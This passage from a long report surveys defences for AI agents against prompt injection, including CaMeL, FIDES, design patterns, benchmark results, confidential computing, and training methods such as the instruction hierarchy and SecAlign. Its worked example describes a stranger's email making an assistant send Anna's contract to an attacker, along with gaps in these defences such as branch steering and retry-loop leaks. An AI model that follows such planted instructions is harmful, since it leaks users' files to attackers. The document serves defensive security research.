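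## What would do for AI agents what encryption does for messages?

Encryption keeps a message secret without anyone having to notice an attack. The closest equivalent for an AI agent would be a limit on its actions that still holds after an attacker has fooled the model. Several research groups assume that attackers will sometimes succeed, so they have built designs that put ordinary software between the model and its tools to limit what planted instructions can make the agent do.

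### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never sees text from outsiders. The quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, stores each piece of outside text in a variable and gives the privileged model only the variable's name.

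Anna's request would go like this:

1. Anna asks the assistant to send the draft contract to Ben, and the controller passes her request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model calls for the contract and for messages that mention Ben. The controller fetches them and stores them as $FILE and $MAIL.
3. The privileged model calls for Ben's address. The controller has the quarantined model look for it in $MAIL, and stores the answer as $ADDRESS.
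4. The privileged model calls for an email to $ADDRESS with $FILE attached, and the controller sends it.

The model that chooses the steps never reads the stranger's sentence, which goes only to the quarantined model, so the sentence can't make the assistant delete Anna's mailbox or forward her other files. But the quarantined model may well give the attacker's address as Ben's, and then the controller sends the contract to the attacker. The design restricts which steps the assistant takes, but one false value in a step that Anna asked for is enough to steal the contract.

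Willison himself called the design "pretty bad". He worried that it would be complicated to build, that one programming mistake could let outside text reach the privileged model, and that users might paste in an attacker's text themselves. He had not noticed the problem with the address. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed it out two years later in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind. In their example, which is almost the same as Anna's, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in meeting notes that an attacker may have altered.

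### CaMeL stops the contract

Their solution, CaMeL, keeps the two models but has the privileged one write a short program from the user's request alone. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with code much like this, adapted here to Anna's request:

```
contract = find_file("draft contract")
mail = search_mail("Ben")
address = ask_quarantined("Find Ben's email address", mail)
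send_email(to=address, attachment=contract)
```

An interpreter, the software that runs the program, records where every value came from. A value computed from another inherits its sources. Before each tool runs, the interpreter checks a policy written in advance. Here the policy lets the assistant search freely but requires approval for email to anyone other than a trusted recipient.

| Line | Result | Recorded source | Policy check |
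|---|---|---|---|
| `contract` | The draft | Anna's file store | Passes |
| `mail` | Several messages, including the stranger's | Outside senders | Passes |
| `address` | The attacker's address | Outside senders, inherited from `mail` | Passes, since the quarantined model has no tools |
| `send_email` | Nothing goes out | The recipient came from outside senders | Fails, so the interpreter refuses or asks Anna |

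The stranger's email fools the quarantined model on the third line, as before. The theft fails on the fourth line because the interpreter checks only where the address came from, and the stranger can't change that by making the email more convincing.

If Ben really had changed his address and written to say so, the interpreter would have stopped on the same line. CaMeL can't distinguish his notice from a forgery, so it leaves the decision to Anna. The program could instead have taken Ben's address from the company directory, which counts as trusted. The contract would then have gone to Ben without a prompt, but a genuine change of address would have had no effect until someone updated the directory.

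Willison liked that CaMeL doesn't use more AI to solve a problem with AI. A detector might catch 99% of planted instructions, but he considers that a failing grade in security because attackers look for the remaining 1%. CaMeL can also protect Anna's privacy. The quarantined model's task is easier, so a small model on her own computer can do it, and the company that runs the privileged model doesn't need to see her mail.

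### Labels and how they combine

Information-flow control labels data by source and secrecy, and blocks actions based on those labels. Computer scientists worked out the theory in the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applied it to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES.

A label in FIDES has two parts. The integrity part is T for trusted or U for untrusted, and the confidentiality part can be the set of people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, their labels combine as well:

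(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

The result of combining two pieces of data is trusted only if both pieces were, and only people who could read both may read it. Suppose the contract is trusted, and Anna, Ben and their colleague Carla may read it. The stranger's email is untrusted, and only Anna and the stranger may read it. A summary of the two would be untrusted, and only Anna could read it.

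Policies then use these labels. One policy that Costa and colleagues describe permits a consequential action only if both the choice of action and its details are trusted. Another permits data to go only to people who may read it. Either would have stopped the assistant from sending Anna's contract to the attacker. The second would have worked even if someone had wrongly marked the attacker's address as trusted, because the attacker is not among the contract's readers. On its own, however, it wouldn't stop an attacker from tricking the assistant into sending Ben an old draft that he may read but Anna hadn't meant to send.

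Labels can also restrict an agent less than the usual response to Willison's lethal trifecta, which is to remove one of the agent's abilities entirely. Anna's assistant could keep access to private files, strangers' mail and outgoing email, as long as no forbidden combination of data passes between them.

Labels spread. Once a model has read an untrusted email, nobody can tell which of its later words the email influenced, so everything it produces afterwards is labelled untrusted and it can do very little. FIDES therefore hides a value in a variable whenever reading the value would make the planner's label more restrictive. If the planner needs to know something about the hidden text, it can get an answer from a quarantined model in a restricted form, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, too little to hold an instruction, so a policy may let the planner act on it.

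An attacker can still flip the answer, and many small answers can together carry a lot of information. Quantitative information-flow control, a related technique mentioned in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), measures how much information gets through instead of treating every leak as total.

### Non-interference

The strongest promise such a system could make is non-interference. Take two complete sets of inputs, x and y, with the same request from Anna and the same files, but with different emails from the stranger. Write x ~ y to mean that their trusted parts are identical. A program P has non-interference if, for all such inputs,

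x ~ y implies P(x) ~ P(y).

This means nothing the stranger writes can change the trusted part of the result. The same definition works for secrets. If two sets of inputs differ only in secret data, an outsider who sees the public results can't tell which set the program received.

Language models complicate this because they choose words partly at random, so two runs can differ even on identical inputs. A policy check may also halt the program. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, therefore compare probabilities and allow for runs that never finish. P(x) and P(y) are compatible if some set of probabilities ω, adding up to at most 1, satisfies

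P(x)(q) ≤ ω(q) and P(y)(q) ≤ ω(q)

for every visible result q. Suppose that with one version of the stranger's email the contract goes to Ben in 60% of runs and the rest halt, and with another version it goes to Ben in 50%. These are compatible, because the email affected only how often the program halted. If the second version sent the contract to the attacker in 60% of runs, ω would have to reach 60% for Ben and 60% for the attacker. That makes 120%, so the program would break the rule.

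The guarantee weakens as halting becomes more common. If the two figures were 40% each, their sum would be 80% and the condition would permit the switch. Garby and colleagues prove that the difference between two compatible sets of results can't exceed the average probability of halting, so a program that nearly always finishes leaks very little.

They proved this property for every program in their own small language for agents and checked the proofs with Lean, a proof-checking program. They also found gaps in CaMeL, which has no comparable proof. Its interpreter marks a variable as secret only when the program actually changes it. If a secret determines whether the program skips a change, the unchanged variable reveals the secret without being marked. Another gap is a retry loop that CaMeL doesn't track, which could let an attacker leak the whole secret one bit at a time.

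FIDES aims for a weaker property called explicit secrecy, which prevents an agent from copying secret data to where outsiders can see it, but not from revealing something through its choice of actions. For example, an assistant might book a large meeting room only if a confidential email confirms a merger. The booking contains nothing from the email, but a colleague who sees it might guess that the merger is happening. Costa and colleagues considered full non-interference too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything confidential could then use hardly any tools whose effects outsiders can see.

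### Agents that do less

A designer can also get some protection by building an agent for one job. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model. They describe six design patterns, including the two-model design and CaMeL's approach of having a model write a program.

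| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker's text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | If the attacker is the user, influence which listed action it picks |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its steps before reading outside text | Change the content of a step, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Get its own document misclassified |
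| Dual model | The planner handles outside text only by variable name | Falsify a value, such as an address |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that software runs on outside text | Falsify content, where the policies permit it |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the earlier step that used the request |

Map-reduce suits the recruitment software that David C described. A separate model would score each CV and could return only a number. A line hidden in one CV could still raise that candidate's score, and might get them an undeserved interview, but it could not reach the model reading a rival's CV.

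All of these patterns rely on least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. To send Ben the contract, Anna's assistant needs to read one file and send one message. It doesn't need her other files or the ability to write to strangers. A tool called Progent enforces limits like these by checking every action against a list of rules, and it can work with an existing agent without changing it. But a model writes the rules and updates them during the task, and an attacker might still trick that model.

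### What the tests found

Most of the test results come from AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts with planted instructions. For *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) collected the published figures for CaMeL and tested Progent themselves. They work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools for agents. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder benchmark and uses it to test CaMeL, Progent and DRIFT, a system that can revise its plan during a task.

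| System and test | Tasks completed, without → with | Successful attacks, without → with | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, AgentDojo | 84% → 77% | None with CaMeL | About 2.8 times the tokens |
| FIDES, AgentDojo | 84% → 50% | 152 → 0 | Not reported |
| Progent, part of AgentDojo | 45% → 27% | 25.8% → 4.2% | About 15 times the model calls |
| CaMeL, AgentDyn | 53% → 0% | 37.8% → 0% | Not reported |
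| Progent, AgentDyn | 53% → 7% | 37.8% → 1.7% | Not reported |
| DRIFT, AgentDyn | 53% → 30% | 37.8% → 0.8% | Not reported |

The studies used different models, so the rows are not a ranking. The FIDES completion figures are simple averages across its four settings, and the Progent figures for AgentDojo count tasks completed while the agent was under attack.

FIDES stopped every attack that broke its policies, but its data labels relied on knowing the attacks in advance. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company labeling its own data wouldn't know which fields attackers will use. The loss of completed tasks is also less serious than it looks, because an ordinary agent under the same policies completed only 42%. A stronger reasoning model helped too. With OpenAI's o1 and the policy checks switched off, FIDES came within 6.3%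 of an ordinary agent on completed tasks.

Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in their own programming language on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's score. CaMeL's losses on tasks that involve payments may therefore be much larger than its 77% average suggests.

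CaMeL scores zero on AgentDyn because it writes its program before seeing what the agent will read during the task. All 60 AgentDyn tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something, compared with only 6 of AgentDojo's 97. AgentDyn's tasks also include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that tells visitors to log in first. Real work falls somewhere between the two benchmarks. If half of an office's requests were like AgentDyn's and the rest like AgentDojo's, CaMeL would complete fewer than 40% of them.

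A planner can prepare for some surprises by writing extra branches into its program. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, did this for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their plans averaged about 40 branches, and an agent with the best of them kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance when a task counted as done if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, the agent completed 28% of the same tasks. It used only 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while a version based on FIDES, which calls its planner again at every step, used 29.6 times as many.

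Most of these tests used models that are now well behind the best. Foerster and colleagues found that results depended mainly on the planner's quality, so newer models have probably narrowed some of the gaps. They can't close them completely, because even an excellent planner can't foresee every instruction that a useful email might contain.

The security results may be too optimistic for another reason. Researchers have mostly tested these systems on attacks that existed before the defence did, according to Narisetty and colleagues. Earlier defences that worked on the model itself also looked strong on such tests, but attackers who knew about the defences later got past most of a group of twelve more than 90% of the time. When Narisetty and colleagues wrote an attack specifically to fool the model that sets Progent's rules, it succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the standard attack.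 This is mildly encouraging, but they used one small model and one style of attack, and disguising the instruction to fool the rule-setting model probably also made it less persuasive to the agent.

Google and Microsoft have published the code for CaMeL and FIDES, and newer systems have followed. *Flowsh* (2026) applies information-flow control to the shell, the program through which an agent runs commands on a computer. *PACE* (2026) bases an agent's permissions on where its data came from, which Progent's rules don't take into account. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives computer-checked definitions for comparing defences.

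### Signed instructions

A digital signature, the method behind passkeys, lets Anna's computer distinguish Ben's genuine notice from a forged one, which CaMeL can't do. In a toy version, Ben's private key is 7 and his public key is the pair 3 and 33. To sign the message "4", his device divides 4⁷ by 33 and sends the remainder, 16, with the message. To check the signature, Anna's computer divides 16³ by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the message. If someone changes the message to "5", the remainder is still 4, so the check fails. In practice, the device signs a short digest of the message instead of the message itself.

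A valid signature proves that someone with Ben's private key signed this exact message. Many mail servers already sign outgoing messages for their whole domain, and Costa and colleagues note that checking these signatures could justify trusting a sender's address. Anna's assistant could then accept a new address for Ben if the notice carried a valid signature from his company, and otherwise stop.

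But a signature can't prove that a message is true or harmless. The stranger can sign the planted email with a valid key of their own. Someone who has taken over Ben's account can sign as Ben, and Ben himself might unknowingly forward a web page with a hidden instruction in it. A good policy would treat the signature as evidence of who sent the message and decide separately what that person may ask for. For example, it could let Ben change where his own mail goes without giving him access to the rest of Anna's files.

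Signatures are especially useful for payments because a payment has an amount and a recipient that software can check. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed records called mandates. A shopper who is present signs the final basket, including its contents and price, while one who wants the agent to buy something later signs the conditions in advance. If Anna signed a mandate for printer paper from an approved supplier for up to $100, a tricked agent could not use it to send $5,000 to a stranger, but it could still buy poor paper for $99.

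This protection depends on who holds the key. In the Grok case, a wallet that required the owner's signature on each amount and recipient would probably have refused the transfer. If the agent had been able to sign for the owner, the transfer would have gone through with a valid signature.

Agents can also have their own keys, so a website can verify which company's agent is visiting. That would help a shop like Amazon, which complained that Perplexity's assistant did not identify itself. But an identity check would not have helped Anna, because her assistant would have sent her contract to the attacker under its own identity. The AI tool in the Binance theft would also have passed the check, because the attackers operated it from an engineer's computer.

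### Where the guarantees run out

Anna might ask her assistant to deal with whatever Ben needs this morning. No planner can write that program in advance, because the steps are in Ben's email. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right steps depend on what the agent reads. They did for only 5% of the office tasks but 44% of the banking tasks, many of which involve opening a document and following its instructions. FIDES can have a quarantined model choose from a short list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding a message, but an attacker can then influence the choice. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem in the field, because nobody has a principled account of which of these tasks an agent can do safely.

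False content is a problem even when the steps are fixed. A planted sentence can make the quarantined model write an empty summary, and no policy blocks showing Anna an empty summary. The false payment details in the invoice Barracuda described would get through the same way. Debenedetti and colleagues explicitly state that CaMeL does not aim to prevent attacks like this.

Agents that work from the screen have a related weakness, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. The plan often includes a step for closing a website's cookie notice, so an advertisement that looks like one can get the agent to click it and land on the attacker's site without adding any step to the plan. The researchers tried having the agent compare the screen with the page's code and consult another model, but neither check reliably stopped the attacks.

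Someone also has to write the policies and assign the labels. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and still finds it hard to reason about access policies, so he is nervous about asking ordinary users to do it. A mistake can remove the guarantee without anyone noticing. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. They expect real systems to fail at this labeling step, when software has to decide who each part of a message came from.

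### Approval prompts

When a policy doesn't determine whether to allow an action, these systems usually ask the user. In his 2023 post, Willison expected this to fail badly, because people who have to approve everything learn to click "OK" as fast as they can. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions. After the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged, Willison pointed out that experts can be fooled too.

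Suppose Anna's assistant asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious. She would see a malicious request about once every 200 working days, and few people would still be reading the prompts after nearly 10,000 harmless ones.

Tracking where data came from can let an assistant ask for confirmation less often and give the user more useful information when it does. An assistant that asks only when a recipient's address came from outside mail might interrupt Anna twice a week. It could also tell her that the address for Ben comes from an email a stranger sent that morning. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think such tracking could make human checks more effective, and a specific warning like this fits Lain and colleagues' finding that short warnings on suspicious emails worked well. Anna could still make the wrong choice, but she would know where the address came from.

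### How close this comes to encryption

These designs meet the guarantee condition better than the other conditions for giving a control encryption's legal standing. A vendor using one could promise that its assistant will never send a file to an address from an outside message without the user's approval. Like encryption's guarantee, this promise would cover attacks nobody has thought of yet, because the check ignores the attacker's wording. The promise depends on correct labels, a sound policy and an interpreter without gaps like those in CaMeL. Encryption can also fail through human error, but any company can adopt the same published standard, while these policies depend on each company's data and tools.

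The vendor would also have to define the threat as planted text that causes the agent to take a forbidden action, excluding false content that only changes an answer.

An outsider could test the promise by planting a new address in a trial mailbox and seeing whether the assistant asks before using it. A few successful trials wouldn't show that every route was closed, so the tester would also need to see the labels and policies. Garby and colleagues' work suggests that testers could eventually rely on a machine-checked proof for the interpreter itself.

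The burden is the main obstacle. People don't notice their phones encrypting messages, but they would notice a general assistant losing a third of its useful work, or all the work that involves following instructions in an email. The burden is much smaller for an assistant with a narrow job. If Anna's assistant only ever sent files to people in the company directory, checking each recipient against that directory would hardly inconvenience her, and it would have kept this attacker from getting any files.

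## Can data stay encrypted when an AI system has to read it?

A vendor could take the comparison with encryption literally and try to keep Anna's data encrypted while her assistant works on it. This is difficult because a model has to process a message to summarise it, and the most capable models run on their providers' servers.

Suppose Ben writes to Anna over an app with end-to-end encryption, so only their two devices can decrypt the message. Anna asks a remote AI assistant to summarise it, and her phone sends the assistant's provider a copy that the provider can read. Nobody has broken the encryption between Anna and Ben, but the provider has become a third party to their conversation, and Ben may not know it.

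### A third party to the conversation

*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of this conflict. Under its strict definition of confidentiality, nobody except the sender and the intended recipients may learn anything about a message, even its first letter or whether it contains a particular word. A provider that received only a summary of Ben's message would still breach confidentiality under this definition.

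"How to Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI" concludes that companies can't train shared models on end-to-end encrypted messages without violating the guarantee that encryption provides. Using a model to answer a user's request may be compatible with the guarantee, preferably on the user's own device. If the processing happens elsewhere, it must be impossible for a third party to see or use the content without breaking the encryption, and the content must be used only for that user's requests. The paper also recommends that AI features stay off until the user turns them on, and that an app not advertise end-to-end encryption without qualification if it lets a third party use messages by default. The advertising recommendation is similar to the FTC's rule against deceptive claims.

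Anna has always been free to show Ben's messages to other people, but an assistant built into a popular app can make this routine for millions of conversations. One person's consent is then enough to share everyone else's messages. If one member of a 20-person group asks for a summary, the other 19 people's messages go to the assistant too.

### Running the model on the phone

The simplest way to keep the provider from reading messages is to run the model on the user's device. Anna's phone downloads the model once, decrypts Ben's message as usual, and writes the summary itself. She still has to trust the phone's operating system and the software around the model, but no message has to leave the phone.

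Memory is the main constraint on running a model on the user's own device. A model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, takes up about 4 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in 4 bits, which a good phone can hold. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes. Some features of Google's Pixel 10 phones use models too large to run on the phones themselves, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google details cloud-based Private AI Compute system for securing Pixel data* (2025).

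A local model isn't automatically private either. In a footnote to *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (2025), a developer at the messaging app Signal points out that a local model with the right permissions could scan someone's files and build an advertising profile from them.

### Sealed machines in a data centre

Confidential computing means processing data inside hardware designed to keep even the machine's operator from reading it. Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment, or enclave. Anna can't inspect a server in a distant data centre, so her phone relies on remote attestation, a signed report from the server's processor about the software it has loaded.

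Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system that works roughly like this:

1. Anna's phone gets an anonymous credential, which proves that it runs the real WhatsApp without revealing whose phone it is.
2. It connects through another company's relay, which hides its internet address from Meta. Meta's software then picks a machine without knowing who is asking.
3. The machine sends its attestation report, which includes a fingerprint of its software. The fingerprint is a short number that changes if anyone alters the software.
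4. The phone checks the chip maker's signature and looks for the fingerprint in a public log, currently kept with the internet company Cloudflare. If either check fails, it sends nothing.
5. The phone and the enclave agree on a key. The phone sends the encrypted messages, and the enclave decrypts them, writes the summary and returns it encrypted. It keeps no access to the messages after the session.

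Apple and Google run similar systems.

| System | Hardware | Checks by outsiders | Examples of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute (2024) | Apple's chips, and since 2026 also Intel, Nvidia and Google chips in Google's data centres | Apple publishes the software and gives researchers access to test machines | Complex requests, including agents that use tools |
| WhatsApp's Private Processing (2025) | AMD processors and Nvidia H100 chips | The public log and a published security audit | Message summaries and writing suggestions |
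| Google's Private AI Compute (2025) | Google's own AI chips | An audit of the initial design | Suggestions and recording summaries on Pixel phones |

Confidential computing slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7% in a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100. That slowdown is small enough for providers to use it with large models. Meta has already extended it from summaries to whole conversations with its assistant, according to Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026).

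The user has to trust more parties than with end-to-end encryption. The chip makers hold the keys behind the attestation reports, and Meta's threat model excludes an attacker who colludes with them. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple says its system in Google's data centres relies on at least two independent vendors to vouch for the software on components that could leak user data, so a key stolen from one vendor should not be enough to fool an iPhone. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident record of all the Google hardware in the system.

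### Weaknesses in the sealed machines

Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine WhatsApp's system before launch. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the auditors found 28 issues, eight of them serious. For example, the fingerprint left out some of the data the machine loaded at start-up. An insider could have changed that data to run hostile software, and the machine would still have passed the phone's check. Because of another flaw, an attacker who broke into an enclave once could have impersonated it indefinitely.

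Meta fully fixed 16 issues before launch and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, which were all minor. The auditors think private AI features of this kind are feasible, but Trail of Bits attributes their security to "getting hundreds of details right". An independent audit is therefore much better evidence of security than a vendor's statement that it uses secure hardware.

Physical attacks are harder to fix. In autumn 2025, separate research teams published three, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, someone with physical access to a server puts a device between its processor and its memory. The parts cost about $50 for one attack and under $1,000 for the others. The attacks defeated protections from both Intel and AMD, and two of the teams extracted keys used to sign attestation reports. Someone with such a key can make an ordinary machine look like a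 sealed one. Intel and AMD exclude such attacks from the protection they promise, which is a problem when the user wants to keep data from the data centre's operator, who has physical access to the servers.

Providers respond by guarding their buildings and making it hard to direct a chosen person's requests to a compromised machine. Suppose an attacker controls one machine in 10,000, and Anna makes 20 requests a day, each sent to a random machine. Over a year, the chance that at least one request reaches the attacker is about 52%. The attacker would get a stray message, perhaps without knowing whose it was. That is much less useful for spying on Anna than reading everything she sends, but it still breaks the promise that nobody else can read her messages.

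### Computing without decrypting

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted data and return an encrypted answer, without having the key. The cryptographer Craig Gentry described the first workable scheme in 2009.

A toy version shows how this is possible. Anna's secret key is 101. To encrypt a 0 or a 1, her phone takes a multiple of 101 and adds a small number, which is even for 0 and odd for 1. It might encrypt 1 as 707 + 7 = 714 and 0 as 404 + 4 = 408.

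The server adds these and gets 1,122. Anna's phone divides by 101 and finds a remainder of 11, which is odd, so the answer is 1, matching 1 + 0. If the server multiplies them instead, it gets 291,312. The remainder is then 28, which is even, so the answer is 0, matching 1 × 0. A computer can build any calculation out of additions and multiplications like these.

The small numbers are called noise, and they grow. If the server multiplies its last result by 714 again, the noise becomes 28 × 7 = 196, which is more than 101. The remainder is now 95, so Anna's phone reads the answer as 1 when it should be 0. Practical schemes use far larger numbers and a different structure, and they refresh the encrypted data before the noise gets too large. Refreshing is slow, and a language model needs billions of operations for each token.

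To keep her messages secret, Anna would have to trust only her phone and the mathematics behind the encryption, not the server's operator or the makers of its chips. But the encryption doesn't prove that the server ran the right model, so a dishonest operator could return a wrong answer without being able to read the question.

Homomorphic encryption is too slow for most assistants. A system called THOR took about ten minutes on one graphics chip to process 128 tokens with BERT, an older model with 110 million parameters that analyses text but doesn't write it. A 2026 system called Cachemir needs just under 100 seconds to produce each token with an 8-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 100-token summary of Ben's message would take almost three hours. The method is already practical for narrower tasks. Apple uses it to let iPhones look up an unknown caller without revealing the number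 to the server.

### Clues in the traffic

An eavesdropper can learn something from encrypted traffic without decrypting it. Chatbots usually send an answer in pieces as the model writes it, and encryption hides the words but not the size of each piece or when it arrives. The cryptographers' guessing game uses two messages of equal length because encryption doesn't hide length.

In 2024, researchers used the sizes of these pieces to reconstruct 29% of AI assistants' responses and infer the topic of 55%. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers published a related attack, Whisper Leak, that uses both size and timing to detect conversations about a chosen subject, such as money laundering. They tested 28 models and simulated an eavesdropper looking for one such conversation among 10,000 others. For many of the models, every conversation the attack flagged was on the chosen subject, but it found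 only 5% to 20% of such conversations.

Providers can reduce the leak by adding random padding or sending several tokens at once. OpenAI, Microsoft and others added padding after being contacted about Whisper Leak. The defences Whisper Leak tested reduced the leak but did not eliminate it. Stronger defences use more data or make the answer appear less smoothly.

Moving the model into an enclave doesn't solve this problem, because the answer still has to cross the network. Meta does guard against a similar leak inside its own data centre. It hides how much traffic goes to the models that classify messages, so that its staff can't infer the models' results. A model on Anna's phone avoids the problem because there is no traffic to watch.

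### Signal's objection

Anna's messages have to be readable on her phone, and AI agents increasingly work there too. Google's and Apple's operating systems now include assistants that can read what an app shows on the screen (Klosowski, 2026, *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*). Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, considers this a threat to the app's existence. She told Fortune that an agent's access to Signal messages "is an attack vector" that defeats the app's purpose (Nolan, 2025, *AI agents are an 'existential threat' to secure messaging*).

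Signal first acted against Microsoft's Recall, a Windows feature that saves a picture of the screen every few seconds. In November, Whittaker (2026) announced in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* that the app would also block screen capture by default on iOS 27, and on Android when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen. She admits that the block is incomplete, because an agent might get the same messages from files on the device. She wants operating system makers to document what agents do with the data they collect, and to give developers a simple way to keep agents out of their apps.

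The companies' replies mostly concern what happens to data once an assistant has it.

- Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said that requests to its cloud system are not stored and that Apple can't read them, according to MacTechNews' *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation*.
- Microsoft has stressed that Recall is optional, encrypts its data and works only on the user's computer, as CyberInsider reported.
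- Meta told Fortune that its AI features run only when people choose to use them, and that its assistant can't read messages unless someone sends them to it.

These protections are real, but they don't fully answer Whittaker, who argues that confidential computing still lets the operating system's maker decide how much privacy an app's users get. Anna's consent also doesn't cover Ben, who may have chosen Signal to keep such systems away from his messages.

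The companies also have a good argument, since the phone is Anna's and she may want help with her messages. Blocking screen capture can also interfere with screen readers for people with impaired sight, as jlund acknowledged when Signal blocked Recall. Signal therefore lets users turn its block off. A separate control for AI agents would be better than a block on all screenshots. Apple has moved some way towards one by letting iPhone users exclude individual apps from Siri's AI features, a change that EFF welcomed in October 2026. Whittaker wrote that Google and Apple were talking to Signal about the wider problem, and that she was cautiously optimistic.

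### A private assistant can still be tricked

Suppose Anna's assistant ran in a flawless enclave. The enclave would decrypt the stranger's email for the model along with her other mail, and the model would follow the planted sentence and send the contract to the attacker. Her phone's checks would all have passed, because the fingerprint covers the software, which the stranger didn't change. Under homomorphic encryption, the server would compute the same harmful instruction, and no one there could read it. Running the model on Anna's phone would not help either if the assistant could still send email.

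Meta lists prompt injection among the threats to Private Processing. It says features built on the system share no data with anyone else, so a planted instruction can't expose messages to outsiders. This protection comes from removing outside communication, one part of Willison's lethal trifecta, and depends little on the sealed hardware.

Web search weakens that answer. If a question needs current information, the model writes a search query, and the enclave sends it unencrypted to Meta, which passes it to a search company. Meta limits the model to five queries per request, each of at most 100 characters, partly to reduce the risk from prompt injection. That still allows 500 characters, enough for a password, a price and a home address. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity to the queries, lets users turn search off and shows them each query, though possibly only after it has been sent.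 The risk is greater for an agent that can send email or make payments, and Apple already uses its cloud system for agents with tools.

Privacy can also make attacks harder to notice. Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike, opposes AI companies' surveillance of their users and runs Confer, a chatbot whose conversations only its users can read (Constantin, 2026, *Marlinspike says AI safety builds 'a machinery of mass surveillance'*). A provider that can't read conversations can't search them for planted instructions after an attack. It could run a detector inside the enclave or on the user's phone, but it would learn less about the attacks the detector missed.

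The two kinds of protection can work together. Software inside an enclave could apply information-flow control, which blocks actions according to where their data came from. Anna's provider then could not read her contract, and her assistant would have to ask her before sending it to an address found in a stranger's email.

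## What would phishing training for AI systems look like?

CaMeL and similar designs limit what an attacker can do after fooling the model. Developers also try to make models harder to fool, and their methods resemble phishing training. Developers show a model many planted instructions, correct it when it follows them, and run drills to see whether it still does.

Many employees in the San Diego trial closed the training page after ten seconds. A model can't skip its training this way, and each correction slightly changes its parameters, so the training nearly always has some effect. But an attacker can write something the training never included, and nobody can be sure in advance how the model will respond.

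### Ranking instructions by where they come from

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, compares a language model to a computer that runs every program with full control of the machine. Operating systems avoid this by giving programs different levels of privilege. The paper proposes teaching models to rank instructions in a similar way, with the developer's system prompt first, then the user's request, and then text from tools, such as emails and web pages. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranking one.

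They trained GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, roughly like this:

1. A model writes practice conversations in which a lower-ranking instruction either fits with a higher-ranking one or contradicts it.
2. If the two fit, the target answer follows both. If they conflict, the target is the answer the model should have given without the lower-ranking instruction.
3. The developers train the model to reproduce these target answers.
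4. They then use reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated answers more likely, to strengthen the same behaviour.

A later paper, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), extends the ranking to five levels and makes the training penalty depend on how serious a violation is.

Anna's request ranks above the stranger's email, so a model that had learned the ranking perfectly would not follow orders in that email. But the planted sentence said that Ben's documents should go to a new address, which a model could interpret as information rather than an order. A genuine notice from Ben would have the same low rank because it would also arrive by email, so the model couldn't use the ranking to decide which of the two to believe.

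The training also depends on the software around the model to label each piece of text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that once text has a privileged label, the training makes the model give it more weight. If a careless developer had an assistant paste incoming mail into the user's part of the conversation, the training could make the assistant easier to trick.

### Learning from a right and a wrong answer

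*SecAlign* (2024) treats resistance to planted instructions as a preference between two answers. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) improves the method, which its developers used to build an openly available model with 70 billion parameters. The training works like this:

1. Take an ordinary exercise that has an instruction and some text to work on, such as "summarise this article".
2. Insert another exercise, such as "translate this menu", into the article at a random position, in the style of a known attack.
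3. Have an unchanged copy of the original model do each exercise separately. The summary becomes the preferred answer and the translation becomes the rejected one.
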